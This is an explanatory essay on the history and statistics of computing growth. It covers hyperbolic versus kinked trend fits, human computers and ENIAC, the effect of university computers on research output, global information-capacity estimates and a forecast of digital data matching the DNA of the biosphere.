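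On these estimates, machines also overtook people around 1950, if a person who did nothing but calculate is counted as supplying 1 unit. Every adding machine still needed a clerk, so this does not mean that machines had replaced people. Nordhaus's index measures what a device can do, not how much work its operators still have.

### Six records that curve upward

Nagy and colleagues used data that the engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. The data cover the three parts of information processing and give two measures of each, one of them per dollar. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

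| Activity | Technical measure | Measure that includes cost | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Data per unit of volume | Data per dollar | Punched cards, magnetic tape, magnetic and optical disks |
| Transmission | Data per second | Data per second, per kilometre and dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | Instructions per second | Instructions per second, per dollar | Mechanical calculators to supercomputers |

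Each series contains only record-breakers, meaning devices that outperformed everything before them. That makes gaps in the data less harmful, because a missing machine matters only if it held a record. Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes exponential growth. Nagy and colleagues replaced the line with a more flexible curve:

log y = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + βt))

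Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the starting level and the initial pace. The shape of the growth curve depends on λ. As λ approaches zero, the right-hand side becomes α + βt, which corresponds to ordinary exponential growth in y.

To see what other values do, write u for 1 + λ(α + βt), so that log y = (1/λ) log u. Differentiating gives a growth rate of β/u. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate, or 0.693u/β. Since u changes in a straight line with time, so does the doubling time, and its slope is 0.693λ. A positive λ makes each doubling take longer than the last, and a negative λ makes it take less time. With a negative λ the doubling time eventually reaches zero, when u = 0. Solving that equation for t gives

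t = −(α + 1/λ)/β

That date is a finite-time singularity. The curve is the hyperbola from Ord's analysis in another form, because y grows at a rate proportional to y raised to the power 1 − λ.

If a hypothetical technology has λ = −0.1 and a doubling time of 10 years in 1900, its doubling time falls by about 0.7 years each decade, to 6.5 years in 1950 and 3.1 in 2000, and reaches zero in 2044.

Nagy and colleagues found a negative λ in all six series, far enough from zero in each to reject simple exponential growth. They also accounted for the tendency of a technology above its trend in one year to be above it the next. A simple regression ignores this tendency, which could exaggerate the significance of the result. The singularity dates had margins of error too wide to be useful.

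The paper's appendix suggests how such a curve might arise. Suppose a record-breaking device needs many separate advances and cannot be built until the last one arrives. Under some further assumptions about cost, performance over time then follows the same equation. A negative λ means that the last advance is certain to arrive by a fixed date. But the same reasoning allows λ to be zero or positive, so it does not predict acceleration.

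### A kink or a curve

If a single straight line doesn't fit, the data could follow either a line with a kink or a curve. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted a second model to each series, made of two exponentials that meet at a date found by computer. This model also fit better than simple exponential growth in all six series.

The joined exponentials and the hyperbola can be compared using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The joined exponentials have six parameters and the hyperbola five, yet the joined exponentials scored better in five of the six series, all except data per second. The differences were much too small to decide between the two. The curves nearly coincide over the years with data and separate only when extended into the future.

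In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) had proposed another alternative, a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. For example, if growth is 3% a year in 1900 and the rate doubles every 25 years, growth reaches 12% in 1950 and 48% in 2000. The doubling time keeps halving but never reaches zero, so there is no singularity.

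Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred the double exponential partly because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of his books, Kurzweil also made an economic argument, pointing out that the resources available for computation grow exponentially, on top of the gains in the machines. When Nagy and colleagues tested the curves, the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six series, again by small margins, but they did not rule out that it might predict best.

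The remaining disagreement is about what a fitted breakpoint means. Nordhaus treats 1944 as a historical event because the trend changed just as mechanical calculators gave way to the precursors of modern computers. Nagy and colleagues cite his break as one possible reading but do not interpret their own breakpoints as technological revolutions. They argue that if a model allows two trends, a third could start next year, so without a deeper theory the model will probably forecast badly. They also quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell almost any story by choosing where to divide a series.

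*What Next?* (1999), by the computer scientist Jim Gray, is an example of that danger. It divides the history of computing's performance per dollar into three growth curves. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years in the first, from 1890 to 1960, and every 2.3 years in the second, from 1955 to 1985. Gray thus places the break more than a decade later than Nordhaus does and credits it to the transistor. Yet Nordhaus's own rates also give a doubling time of seven years when averaged over 1890 to 1960, a period with 55 very slow years and 15 very fast ones. The two accounts may agree almost completely about the facts and differ only in where they divide the series.

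Nordhaus's data for other decades are also evidence against matching breakpoints with inventions. Transistors entered computers in the 1950s, but the cost of calculation kept falling at about the same rate. Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971, shortly before the slowest decade since the war. No comparable invention accompanied the acceleration of 1985. Nordhaus remarks that the enormous gains of the last three decades in his data came from improving a largely unchanged design. Of the two clear accelerations, only the one in the 1940s coincided with a new kind of machine.

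A smooth curve fits the same decades no better. On a hyperbola or a double exponential, the growth rate rises every decade. But in Nordhaus's data it rose from almost nothing to 45% around 1945, fell for the next three decades and then more than tripled. The data used by Nagy and colleagues may be smoother because they include only record-holders.

On balance, the 1940s should count as a trend break in the speed and price of calculation. The change was about fifteenfold, plain addition speed confirms it, and a new kind of machine explains it. The exact year matters much less, because the prewar figures are too weak to rule out a build-up over the preceding decade or two. It is unclear whether storage and transmission had a similar break, since a smooth acceleration fits those series about as well and Nordhaus's evidence covers only calculation.

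The statistics do not support the stricter continuity view that computation grows as a pure exponential, since all six series depart from one. Jurvetson takes this view in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), observing that wars and depressions left no lasting mark on the trend in computing. He argues that each technology follows an S-curve, but that a general capability such as computation tends to follow a pure exponential as one technology takes over from another. Such handovers did occur, and they explain how growth continued past the limits of gears, relays and tubes.

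### After 2006

Forecasting tests these curves better than another fit to the same data. Growth would have continued at its late-twentieth-century rate if the joined exponentials were simply extended, but would have kept accelerating under either the hyperbola or the double exponential.

Progress on some measures had already slowed. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. The capacity of the main type of computer memory chip had quadrupled every three years for two decades, but it only doubled between 2006 and 2010. The cost of hard-disk storage rose for a while after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. But when MIRI extended Koh and Magee's data on instructions per dollar, the trend still looked exponential.

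In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 using the performance and price of individual chips. They explain that until about 2004, a chip's power consumption depended on its area rather than its number of transistors, so manufacturers could double the number without using more electricity. When that stopped being true, heat kept clock speeds from rising, and manufacturers improved performance by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up work that can be divided into independent parts but do little for a single long calculation.

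Their paper covers central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and have become the standard hardware for AI. The table converts their rates from base-10 logarithms to Nordhaus's scale. It also includes a later estimate for AI chips from the research institute Epoch AI.

| Chips | Period | Annual fall in the cost of calculation | Time for the cost to halve |
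|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2000–05 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| | 2005–15 | 21% | 3.4 years |
| | 2015–22 | 3% | 21 years |
| GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2006–15 | 33% | 2.1 years |
| | 2015–22 | 19% | 3.7 years |
| AI chips (Epoch AI) | 2023–25 | 40% | 1.7 years |

Since 2015 the cost of calculation on CPUs has fallen at about the same pace as in the years before the war. That pace is an average of four benchmarks, and it is much slower because of one of them, which measures single tasks that use decimal numbers. The cost of performance on those tasks rose, perhaps because demand for such chips was growing and the pandemic disrupted supply. On the other three benchmarks, the cost fell by an average of 9% a year, still much more slowly than in any decade between 1945 and 2006.

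Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s. Until then, CPUs kept improving at nearly their old rate on work that uses many cores. In their price figures, though, the pace of improvement had already halved after 2005. They also chose both breakpoints themselves rather than estimating them from the data. They picked 2005 because of the known change in power consumption, and 2015 to space the two roughly evenly.

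Much also depends on how quickly users moved from CPUs to GPUs, and there are no good statistics on this. If GPUs made up 5% of computing by 2022, the combined cost fell by about 4% a year after 2015. If they made up half, it fell by 19% a year, which would mean hardly any slowdown from the 21% a year of the decade before.

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* weights each AI chip by what buyers spent on it each quarter, rather than by a guessed share. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year in ordinary terms, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then grew by close to 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

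Three years of data with one burst are not enough to show whether the trend has changed, but a longer comparison suggests that it hasn't. Nvidia's GB300, which began shipping in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance. Performance per dollar therefore doubled every 1.7 years over those nine years, the same rate as since 2023. These figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and real programs often run well below them.

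AI chips are therefore improving about as fast as computers did between 1945 and 1975, and more slowly than computers did from 1985 to 2006. Since 2006, calculations per dollar have not doubled at ever-shorter intervals, as they would on a hyperbola or a double exponential. The amount of AI computing that people buy has grown faster than calculations per dollar. Spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. Buying more chips therefore added more capacity than improving them did, as was also true of adding machines before 1920.

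## Electronic computers take over from human ones, 1945 to 1970

Until the 1940s, a "computer" was usually a person who calculated for a living. Calculating speed jumped during that decade, and the occupation disappeared within about twenty years. Surviving records show which parts of the work machines took over, which parts people kept, and what researchers did with the extra capacity.

### Human computers

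People organised large calculations long before they had machines for them. In the 1750s the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut predicted a comet's return by splitting the arithmetic among several people, an innovation The New Atlantis credits to him. PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society* recounts that the engineer Gaspard de Prony later used Adam Smith's idea of the division of labour to prepare nineteen volumes of tables for the French revolutionary government.

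The Mathematical Tables Project in New York took this furthest. The US government started it in 1938 to give unemployed people work. According to *Prehistory*, a history page from the US standards agency NIST, it grew to about 450 people, the largest computing organisation in the world. Mathematicians led by Gertrude Blanch reduced each problem to simple arithmetic and set out the steps on worksheets. Most workers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two did division. They didn't understand negative numbers, so they used black and red pencils. A sign on the wall gave the rules: black plus black makes black, red plus red makes red, and any sheet that mixes the two goes to Group 2.

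Another group checked the results. NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project* reports that few errors, if any, ever turned up in the published tables. Desk calculators were common by then, but most of the workers used pencil and paper because the project existed to employ as many people as possible.

During the Second World War the US Army needed firing tables, booklets that gave gunners the gun angle needed for each distance, with allowances for wind and temperature. *The Women of ENIAC* (Fritz, 1996) gathers the recollections of women who calculated these tables at the University of Pennsylvania. Kathleen McNulty, who had just graduated in mathematics, found a room of people with desk calculators and large sheets of columned paper. They calculated a shell's path in small steps, using its position and speed at one moment to work out those at the next. A textbook on the method didn't help her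 much, but she learned it once someone showed her each step. At one point about 100 women worked there in two shifts. Each shift could continue the trajectories that the last had left unfinished because the sheets held everything the next person needed to know.

### What ENIAC took over

The Army paid the same university to build ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic digital computer, which began running at the end of 1945. According to the American Physical Society (APS), calculating the trajectory of a shell that flies for 60 seconds took a skilled person with a desk calculator about 20 hours and took ENIAC 30 seconds. Once someone had set it up, ENIAC could therefore calculate 40 such trajectories in 20 minutes, about as many as a hundred people would have finished in an eight-hour day.

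That makes ENIAC 2,400 times as fast as a person, or 1,440 times if the calculation took 12 hours by hand, the figure the University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives. But the Army already had the differential analyzer, a mechanical device that represented changing quantities by the rotation of its parts. It took 15 minutes, so for this calculation ENIAC was only 30 times as fast as the best existing machine. ENIAC's larger advantage was that people could set it up for entirely different problems.

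ENIAC did 5,000 additions a second, but this speed was of little use if a person still had to direct each stage. The Harvard Mark I, a slower machine from 1944, read its arithmetic instructions from punched paper tape. To repeat a sequence, the staff glued the ends of the tape together, and when the repetitions finished, an operator put in the next tape. People could keep up because each pass took minutes. ENIAC was too fast for this, so its designers made the machine control the sequence as well, with each unit sending an electrical pulse to the next when it finished its task.

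| Part of the work | By hand | Harvard Mark I | ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method and planning the steps | Mathematicians | Mathematicians and coders | Scientists and programmers |
| Arithmetic | Human computers | Machine | Machine |
| Keeping intermediate results | Worksheets | Machine | Machine |
| Moving to the next sequence of steps | Human computers | Operators changing tapes | Machine |

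Planning the steps of a calculation became a separate job. In 1945 the Army chose six of its women computers, including McNulty, to prepare problems for ENIAC. They had no manuals, so they learned the machine from its diagrams and the engineers. They worked out what each unit should do and when, then set switches and plugged in cables. Two of them calculated a test trajectory by hand, exactly as ENIAC would do it, so the team could check the machine step by step.

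The night before ENIAC's public demonstration in February 1946, the trajectory program ran perfectly except that the simulated shell didn't stop when it reached the ground. Betty Snyder worked out the cause overnight and fixed it the next morning by flipping one switch. A person doing the calculation by hand would have known to stop at the ground, but a programmer had to foresee such things and build them into the machine's set-up.

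In *Where Code Comes From*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, the historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley trace the word "programming" to ENIAC's control circuits. In 1944 the "master programmer" was a pair of boxes full of electronics. By late 1945 the team had begun to use "programming" for the human work of planning a calculation. Part of that work was soon automated also. In the early 1950s programs called assemblers began to produce the numerical codes that people had been looking up, and in 1957 IBM released FORTRAN, which turned mathematical expressions into working programs.

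Hand calculation continued after 1945. Homé McAllister joined the Army's laboratory in July 1946, five months after ENIAC's demonstration, to compute firing tables by hand. When she moved to ENIAC, she and the other programmers each kept a desk calculator for preparing tests. For five years ENIAC was the only fully electronic computer running in the United States, according to the Computer History Museum's *Programming the ENIAC*. By the 1960s, The Christian Science Monitor reports, machines did nearly all the number-crunching. They had replaced people at arithmetic, since another person with a pencil no longer improved the result, but they still extended human work in the whole job of producing a firing table or solving a scientific problem.

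### Forecasting the weather

In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather. It divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells, uses the laws of physics to work out how conditions in each will change over a short time, and then repeats the process. He tried it by hand for one place and date. According to *The Development of Atmospheric General Circulation Models*, by Donner, Schubert and Somerville, he calculated a change in surface pressure of 145 hectopascals in six hours, a totally unrealistic figure equal to about a seventh of normal atmospheric pressure.

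A faster computer alone would not have corrected Richardson's forecast. In the late 1940s the meteorologist Jule Charney revised the equations to leave out sound waves and gravity waves, which matter little to large weather systems and had contributed to the error in Richardson's forecast. The simpler equations also needed less calculation. In April 1950 Charney's group used them on ENIAC to make a series of 24-hour forecasts over North America, which NASA Earth Observatory's *Weather Forecasting Through the Ages* describes as successful.

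The grid had 270 points about 700 kilometres apart. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so the team was, in its own words, "just able to keep pace with the weather" (quoted in History of Information). Much of that time went on handling some 25,000 punched cards per forecast. McAllister recalled that people had to tabulate the output of each run and sort the cards into a new order before the machine could continue. Lynch notes in *The ENIAC Forecasts* that the results were good enough that forecasters were using such methods routinely within about five years.

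Richardson's general approach took 28 years to become workable because it needed better equations as well as a machine that could carry it out. Historians often attribute the delay to a lack of computing power alone.

### Computers reach the universities

A few famous examples can't show how common such bottlenecks were. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (2026), Aldighieri and Malpassi, two economists at Northwestern University, looked for these bottlenecks across American research. They combined 82 surveys from the period into a database of 2,200 computer installations at 184 universities, then linked it to the papers that researchers there published.

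The first of these universities got computers in 1951 and the last in 1969. The order depended partly on luck and money. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, about $15 million today. New York University got one in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago did not get one until May 1958, when the manufacturer donated it. Researchers without a computer on campus had few alternatives. Staff at Oregon State University could send work to a centre in Los Angeles, but some had to travel there to correct their programs.

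Aldighieri and Malpassi searched papers from 1940 to 1944 for terms such as "slide rule", "desk calculator" and "least squares" to find out which subjects had the most use for a computer. They then measured how many papers in the same subjects mentioned computers in 1960 to 1964. Earlier calculation explains 72% of the variation in later computer use across 26 broad fields and 36% across 252 narrower subfields. The search terms also include "differential equation" and "eigenvalue", so they partly identify mathematical subjects rather than those in which people did the most arithmetic.

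Their main method, called a triple-difference design, makes three comparisons:

- They compare research at a university before and after it got its first computer. On its own this proves little, since American science was growing anyway.
- They compare that change with the change at universities still waiting for a computer, which removes growth common to all of them.
- Within each university, they compare subjects that had relied heavily on calculation ("exposed" subjects) with those that hadn't. This removes anything that lifted the whole university, such as a large donation.

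Suppose publications at a university with a computer grow by 60% in exposed subjects and 40% in the others, while at a university without one they grow by 30% and 25%. The gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the computer is the difference, 15 points.

The main assumption is that, without computers, the gap between exposed and other subjects would have changed in the same way at both kinds of university. This assumption would fail if universities tended to buy computers just as they were expanding physics and engineering for other reasons. Aldighieri and Malpassi reply that money for computers often came from dedicated grants and donations, and that they classified subjects by papers written before electronic computers existed. These are good reasons to doubt that the whole effect is spurious, but neither rules out that some universities favoured their quantitative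 departments in several ways at once.

Ten years after a computer arrived at a university, exposed subjects in the physical sciences had gained about 15% in publications and 22% in citations per paper, relative to the other subjects. In the social sciences the gains were 10% and 32%. Results for the life and health sciences were inconclusive, which is less surprising because earlier calculation predicted computer use poorly there. Papers mentioning computers began to appear as soon as the machines arrived, and the other effects built up over the following years. The ten-year figures are based on only part of the sample, because every university had a computer by 1969 and so only those that installed one by 1958 can be compared ten years later with any that still had none.

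A separate set of estimates measures each subfield's total gain, without comparing subjects at the same university. These estimates have been less stable. In slides from March 2026, Aldighieri and Malpassi put the gain in publications at 24% for subfields near the top of the range in earlier calculation and 10% for those near the bottom. Their April paper put these gains at 31% and 17%. The estimated gains in citations per paper rose from 29% and 12% to 51% and 24%. In both versions, subfields near the top gained about twice as much as those near the bottom, or more, so the pattern is more certain than the size of the gains.

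### A hundredfold more calculation, 15% more papers

Computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1945 and 1970, or a hundredfold every ten years. A 15% gain in publications over ten years is 1.4% a year. Even the highest of the April estimates, 51% more citations per paper, is far smaller than a hundredfold increase. Counts of papers and citations are crude measures of knowledge, and one protein structure may matter more than a thousand routine papers. Still, a large break in the speed of calculation produced only a modest change in the amount of published science, presumably because research also needs questions, data, experiments and people, none of which had grown a hundredfold.

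Researchers first used computers largely for work they already wanted to do. Among papers that used or mentioned computers, 22% used them for numerical computation and 19% for statistics, both of which people had long done by hand. These papers also drew more on neglected older work. Their oldest reference was on average 1.3 years older than in comparable papers, and it scored 32% higher on a measure of how long a paper went unnoticed before others began to cite it. Quick gains also fit this account, since researchers would have taken longer to publish if they had needed to think of new questions first.

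Simulation was closer to a new kind of research. To simulate a system, a scientist sets out the rules it follows and then calculates how it would behave. ENIAC in Action's *ENIAC Monte Carlo Poster* describes an early case from 1947, a program that Klara von Neumann coded for ENIAC. It used the Monte Carlo method, which follows many possible courses of events and uses random numbers to determine what happens at each step. Dynamic modelling and simulation made up another 21% of computer papers between 1950 and 1970.

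Aldighieri and Malpassi found that after a university got a computer, simulation and work on methods each made up a growing share of its research, while the share based on experiments and observation fell. The number of experimental and observational papers kept rising, so the new work added to the old. Papers that were mainly simulations made up only about 1% of the total in the 1950s and 1960s, though software classified the papers and its labels are imperfect.

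### Haigh on the recurring revolution

Haigh is sceptical of the idea of a computer revolution. In *We Have Never Been Digital* (2014), another column in *Communications of the ACM*, he points out that people have been announcing one since at least 1949, when Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* became the first book on electronic computers for a general audience. In 1953, before any American company had used a computer for administration, the business systems specialist W. B. Worthington promised changes "far beyond those effected by printing". When companies did start using computers this way, the results almost always disappointed them because the machines needed more staff, took longer to get running and were less flexible than expected.

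Hundreds of companies bought computers before anyone had shown that the machines would pay for themselves. Worthington had warned that few businesses could risk giving a competitor a five-year lead. Haigh counts two later waves of enthusiasm, one around 1980 about microcomputers and the "information society" and one in the 1990s about the internet. He borrows the historian Gabrielle Hecht's term "rupture talk" for the claim that a technology is so powerful that it frees people from history. Anyone who believes this has a reason to ignore precedents, including those that suggest change will be slower, patchier or less dramatic than promised. But people keep using old tools alongside new ones, as someone doing home repairs uses both an electric drill and a hammer.

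Some experts made the opposite mistake and underestimated the demand for computers. In the late 1940s Howard Aiken, who had conceived the Harvard Mark I, said there would never be enough work for more than one or two such computers. Historians can find statements from the time to support either view, which is a good reason to prefer the installation records.

Those records count against one part of Haigh's argument, because university science benefited from computers within years, so the slow and disappointing start in offices was not typical everywhere. They support his point that the effects were uneven, since the gains were largest where people had already been calculating and were hard to detect in medicine and biology. The effect could also be uneven within one discipline. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How the computer transformed economics. And didn’t* calls the success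 of computer-based approaches in economics highly selective.

Aldighieri and Malpassi did not study offices, so their work does not contradict Haigh's account of them. The results may have differed because different things held back scientific and office work. A physicist with an equation too long to solve by hand needed little besides faster arithmetic. Much of a company's paperwork consisted of collecting, entering and correcting records, which a faster calculator did little to speed up. If so, the same machine could quickly help a physics department but disappoint a payroll office, and neither case would be a reliable guide to the economy as a whole.

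## The world's digital information, and the forecast that it will match the biosphere's

For a few years after 1945, ENIAC supplied most of the electronic computing in the United States. By the 1980s computers had spread into offices, homes and household appliances, so no list of leading machines could show how much information the world could process. Hilbert and López estimated the total for 1986 to 2007 by multiplying the number of devices of each kind by the capacity of one device. In *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp later compared the world's stored data with the DNA of all living things and forecast that the two would be equal in about 110 years.

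### Counting 60 technologies

The count draws on more than 1,100 sources, including postal statistics, paper production records and lists of supercomputers. Analogue media such as video cassettes hold no binary digits, so Hilbert and López estimated the number of digits needed to reproduce their content. For analogue television, they calculated the digits in each frame from the screen's resolution. For telephone and radio, they used a theorem from information theory that gives the smallest number of digits needed to reproduce a sound wave.

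They then converted these digits into the amount of information that the same hardware could hold with the best compression available in 2007. In an invented example, a storage device has two units of space, one filled with an uncompressed image and the other with text compressed to half its size, so it holds 1 + 2 = 3 bits of information. A year later there are two devices with six units each. Images compressed 11 to 1 fill eight of the twelve units, and text compressed 5 to 1 fills the other four, which makes 88 + 20 = 108 bits. The total has grown 36-fold because the number of devices doubled, the space on each tripled, and better compression multiplied the information per unit of space by six.

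Video compression improved in steps, by a factor of sixty in total from 1986 to 2007. Common methods shrank a film 20-fold in 1993 and 27-fold in 2000. On average, a disk of the same size could hold 22% more film each year.

The researchers made estimates for only four years, 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007, because statistics on compression were so scarce. These give three periods of growth, which they consider the minimum for seeing the shape of a curve. A sudden jump between two of those years would appear only as a higher average growth rate over those seven years.

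| Activity | Annual growth, 1986–2007 (2011 estimate) | Revised in 2012 | Doubling time at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation on general-purpose computers | 58% | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Storage | 23% | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 7% | 10 years |

The revised rate for storage is better because it matches the totals at the start and end of the period. Broadcasting grew about as fast as the world economy, and the other three activities grew several times faster.

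### Did storage speed up when it went digital?

The digital share of the world's stored information rose from less than 1% in 1986 to 94% in 2007. If digital technology caused a break in the growth of storage, the total should have started growing much faster at some point between those years.

The world's capacity to store information grew only slightly faster after 2000 than before. It was 2.6 exabytes in 1986, 54 in 2000 and 309 in 2007, so growth averaged 24% a year up to 2000 and 28% a year afterwards. If the 2007 total is a fifth too high, the difference disappears. Hilbert and López report that in 1993 the world could have stored 3% of what it communicated. If communication grew steadily, storage capacity in 1993 would have been very roughly 20 exabytes, and it would have grown more slowly from 1993 to 2000 than in the previous seven years.

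Digital storage grew by at least 56% a year, but total storage grew at a nearly constant rate. Analogue storage also expanded rapidly until about 2000, and digital storage then supplied the growth. Film, vinyl, video cassettes and other analogue media held at least 27 exabytes in 2000, ten times as much as in 1986, and about 19 in 2007. Digital storage became the larger part of the total only in the early 2000s. If analogue storage had also grown at one steady rate, the growth rate of the total would have risen from about 10% a year to more than 50%, as it would for a combined total of people and faster-growing machines.

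Growth in the world's total computing capacity, including the specialised chips inside other machines, did accelerate, from 63% a year between 1986 and 1993 to 87% between 1993 and 2000 and 95% between 2000 and 2007. In the mid-1990s, graphics chips overtook microcontrollers, the small processors in cars and kitchen appliances, as the largest source of capacity. These two increases in the growth rate fit a gradual acceleration better than a single trend break, but three averages are too few to rule out a break.

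### AI chips since 2022

The full count ends in 2007. Hilbert's *Information & Communication Quantity* extends the estimates for storage and communication to 2014, but it extrapolates from the old estimates instead of counting again. The most detailed recent figures for computing cover only chips made for AI.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing capacity of AI chips sold by January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Under the method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. The estimates are based on company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage, and most have a margin of error of about 1.5-fold in either direction. Together the chips would draw more than 10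 gigawatts of power, about twice the average consumption of New York City.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. According to Epoch AI, the capacity bought each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By May 2026 the estimate of total sales up to the end of 2025 had risen to about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were already running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

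The growth rate also depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 gives growth of 2.6-fold in a year for raw computing capacity but 4.6-fold for the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is far faster than anything in the table for 1986 to 2007, but it applies only to AI chips, and its effect on the total depends on their share. Suppose AI chips grow 2.5-fold in a year and all other computing grows by 60%. The total then grows by 61% if AI chips make up 1% of it at the start of the year, 69% if they make up 10%, and 105% if they make up half. Without a count of all the world's computing since 2007, nobody can say which case applies.

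Fast-growing technologies have not always raised the growth rate of the total. Two-way telecommunication grew four times as fast as broadcasting from 1986 to 2007, but it carried only about 3% of all bits in 2007, so total communication grew by 7% a year. Graphics chips, however, came to provide enough of all computing to raise its growth rate. Selection is also a problem, because some part of computing is always growing much faster than the rest, and people naturally measure the part that is attracting money and attention. A fair test for a break would measure growth in the same total before and after AI chips arrived.

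### Digital information as an evolutionary transition

Gillings and colleagues argue that a merger of biological and digital information could be the next "major transition", a larger claim than any growth rate could support. Biologists use the term for a change in how living things store and pass on information, often one in which separate units join into a larger one. For example, early life probably stored its genetic information in RNA and later moved it to DNA. Single cells combined into bodies, and language joined people into societies with shared knowledge.

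They compare digital files with genes on several points. Both replicate, though digital copying can be far more accurate. RNA copying makes roughly one error per 10,000 to a million units, DNA copying makes one per 100 million to 10 billion, and digital equipment can make as few as one per 10¹⁷. Both undergo selection, since some messages spread to millions of people while others never leave their author's account. Both also act on the world, genes by building bodies and software by setting prices, assigning work or regulating a pacemaker. New combinations arise in both, though people usually edit files on purpose, whereas genetic mutations are random.

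Most of these points also apply to printed books. Printers copied texts accurately, readers decided which ones spread, and authors combined old works into new ones. Gillings and colleagues place print within the earlier transition to culture, so copying and selection can't be what makes digital information a separate transition. Digital information is new because a program can act without anyone reading it. Gillings and colleagues accept that digital systems can't reproduce without a supply of energy and instructions, but reply that an animal can't reproduce without food either. The comparison is weak, because an animal finds its own food, while people still build, power and repair the factories and data centres on which software depends.

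They leave open whether the two kinds of information will compete or divide the work between them. Data volumes cannot settle this, and they have little to do with whether a transition is happening at all. Everything that people have ever said or written is minute beside the DNA on Earth, yet Gillings and colleagues count language as a transition. Matching DNA byte for byte is therefore not a requirement. (They also point to the shrinking intervals between past transitions, the kind of evidence on which counts of historical milestones rely.)

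### Reworking the 110-year forecast

The forecast compares the world's digital storage with the information in its DNA. For digital storage, Gillings and colleagues use 5 zettabytes (5 × 10²¹ bytes) in 2014. For DNA, they start from a published estimate of 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs in all the cells on Earth. Each pair is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record. At four pairs to a byte, the total is 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes.

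DNA is ahead by a factor of 2.65 × 10¹⁵, or about 51 doublings. If digital storage grows at a constant annual rate g, the time it needs to catch up is

years = ln(2.65 × 10¹⁵) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Gillings and colleagues estimate that the world's digital information is growing by 30–38% a year, but they give only one date for when it will match the biosphere's, about 110 years away. That date is right only if growth stays at the top of their range.

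| Annual growth | Years from 2014 | Date of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88 | 2102 |
| 38% | 110 | 2124 |
| 30% | 135 | 2149 |
| 25% | 159 | 2173 |
| 23% | 172 | 2186 |

The 2014 figure of 5 zettabytes is also doubtful. It is about 16 times the total that Hilbert and López counted for 2007, which implies growth of about 50% a year, twice the rate of the previous two decades. Continued growth at 25% would have given about 1.5 zettabytes. The forecast's growth rate of 30% or more appears to come from the same extrapolation as this high starting figure, rather than from a separate measurement. Gillings and colleagues write that digital storage had doubled about every 2.5 years for three decades, which is close to the rate needed to get from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 5 zettabytes in 2014.

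Over such a long period, the crossing date depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting level. Starting with 1.5 zettabytes instead of 5 delays the crossing by only four to six years, while lowering the growth rate from 38% to 25% delays it by half a century. The rate would also have to hold for at least five times as long as the 21 years that Hilbert and López measured.

If digital information keeps growing exponentially for long enough, it will almost certainly exceed the information stored in DNA. Hilbert said in a USC announcement (2011) that the amount of information in nature is enormous but stays fairly constant. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any constant quantity, so the forecast adds only a date to what the assumption of endless growth already implies.

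### How earlier forecasts turned out

The target dates of some shorter-term forecasts of data volume have already passed. In *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, Makarenko (2011) fitted two curves to estimates of annual world production of digital data, which rose from 186 exabytes in 2006 to a projected 2,502 in 2012. One was an exponential growing by 50% a year. The other was an S-curve that levelled off at 13.2 zettabytes a year, with its midpoint in mid-2015 and 90% of the ceiling reached by 2020.

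He preferred the S-curve to the exponential because it fitted slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99994 against 0.99969. He also pointed out that exponential growth would produce more bits than there are particles in the universe by 2342. The second point rules out three more centuries of growth at the same rate, but it has no bearing on the next ten years.

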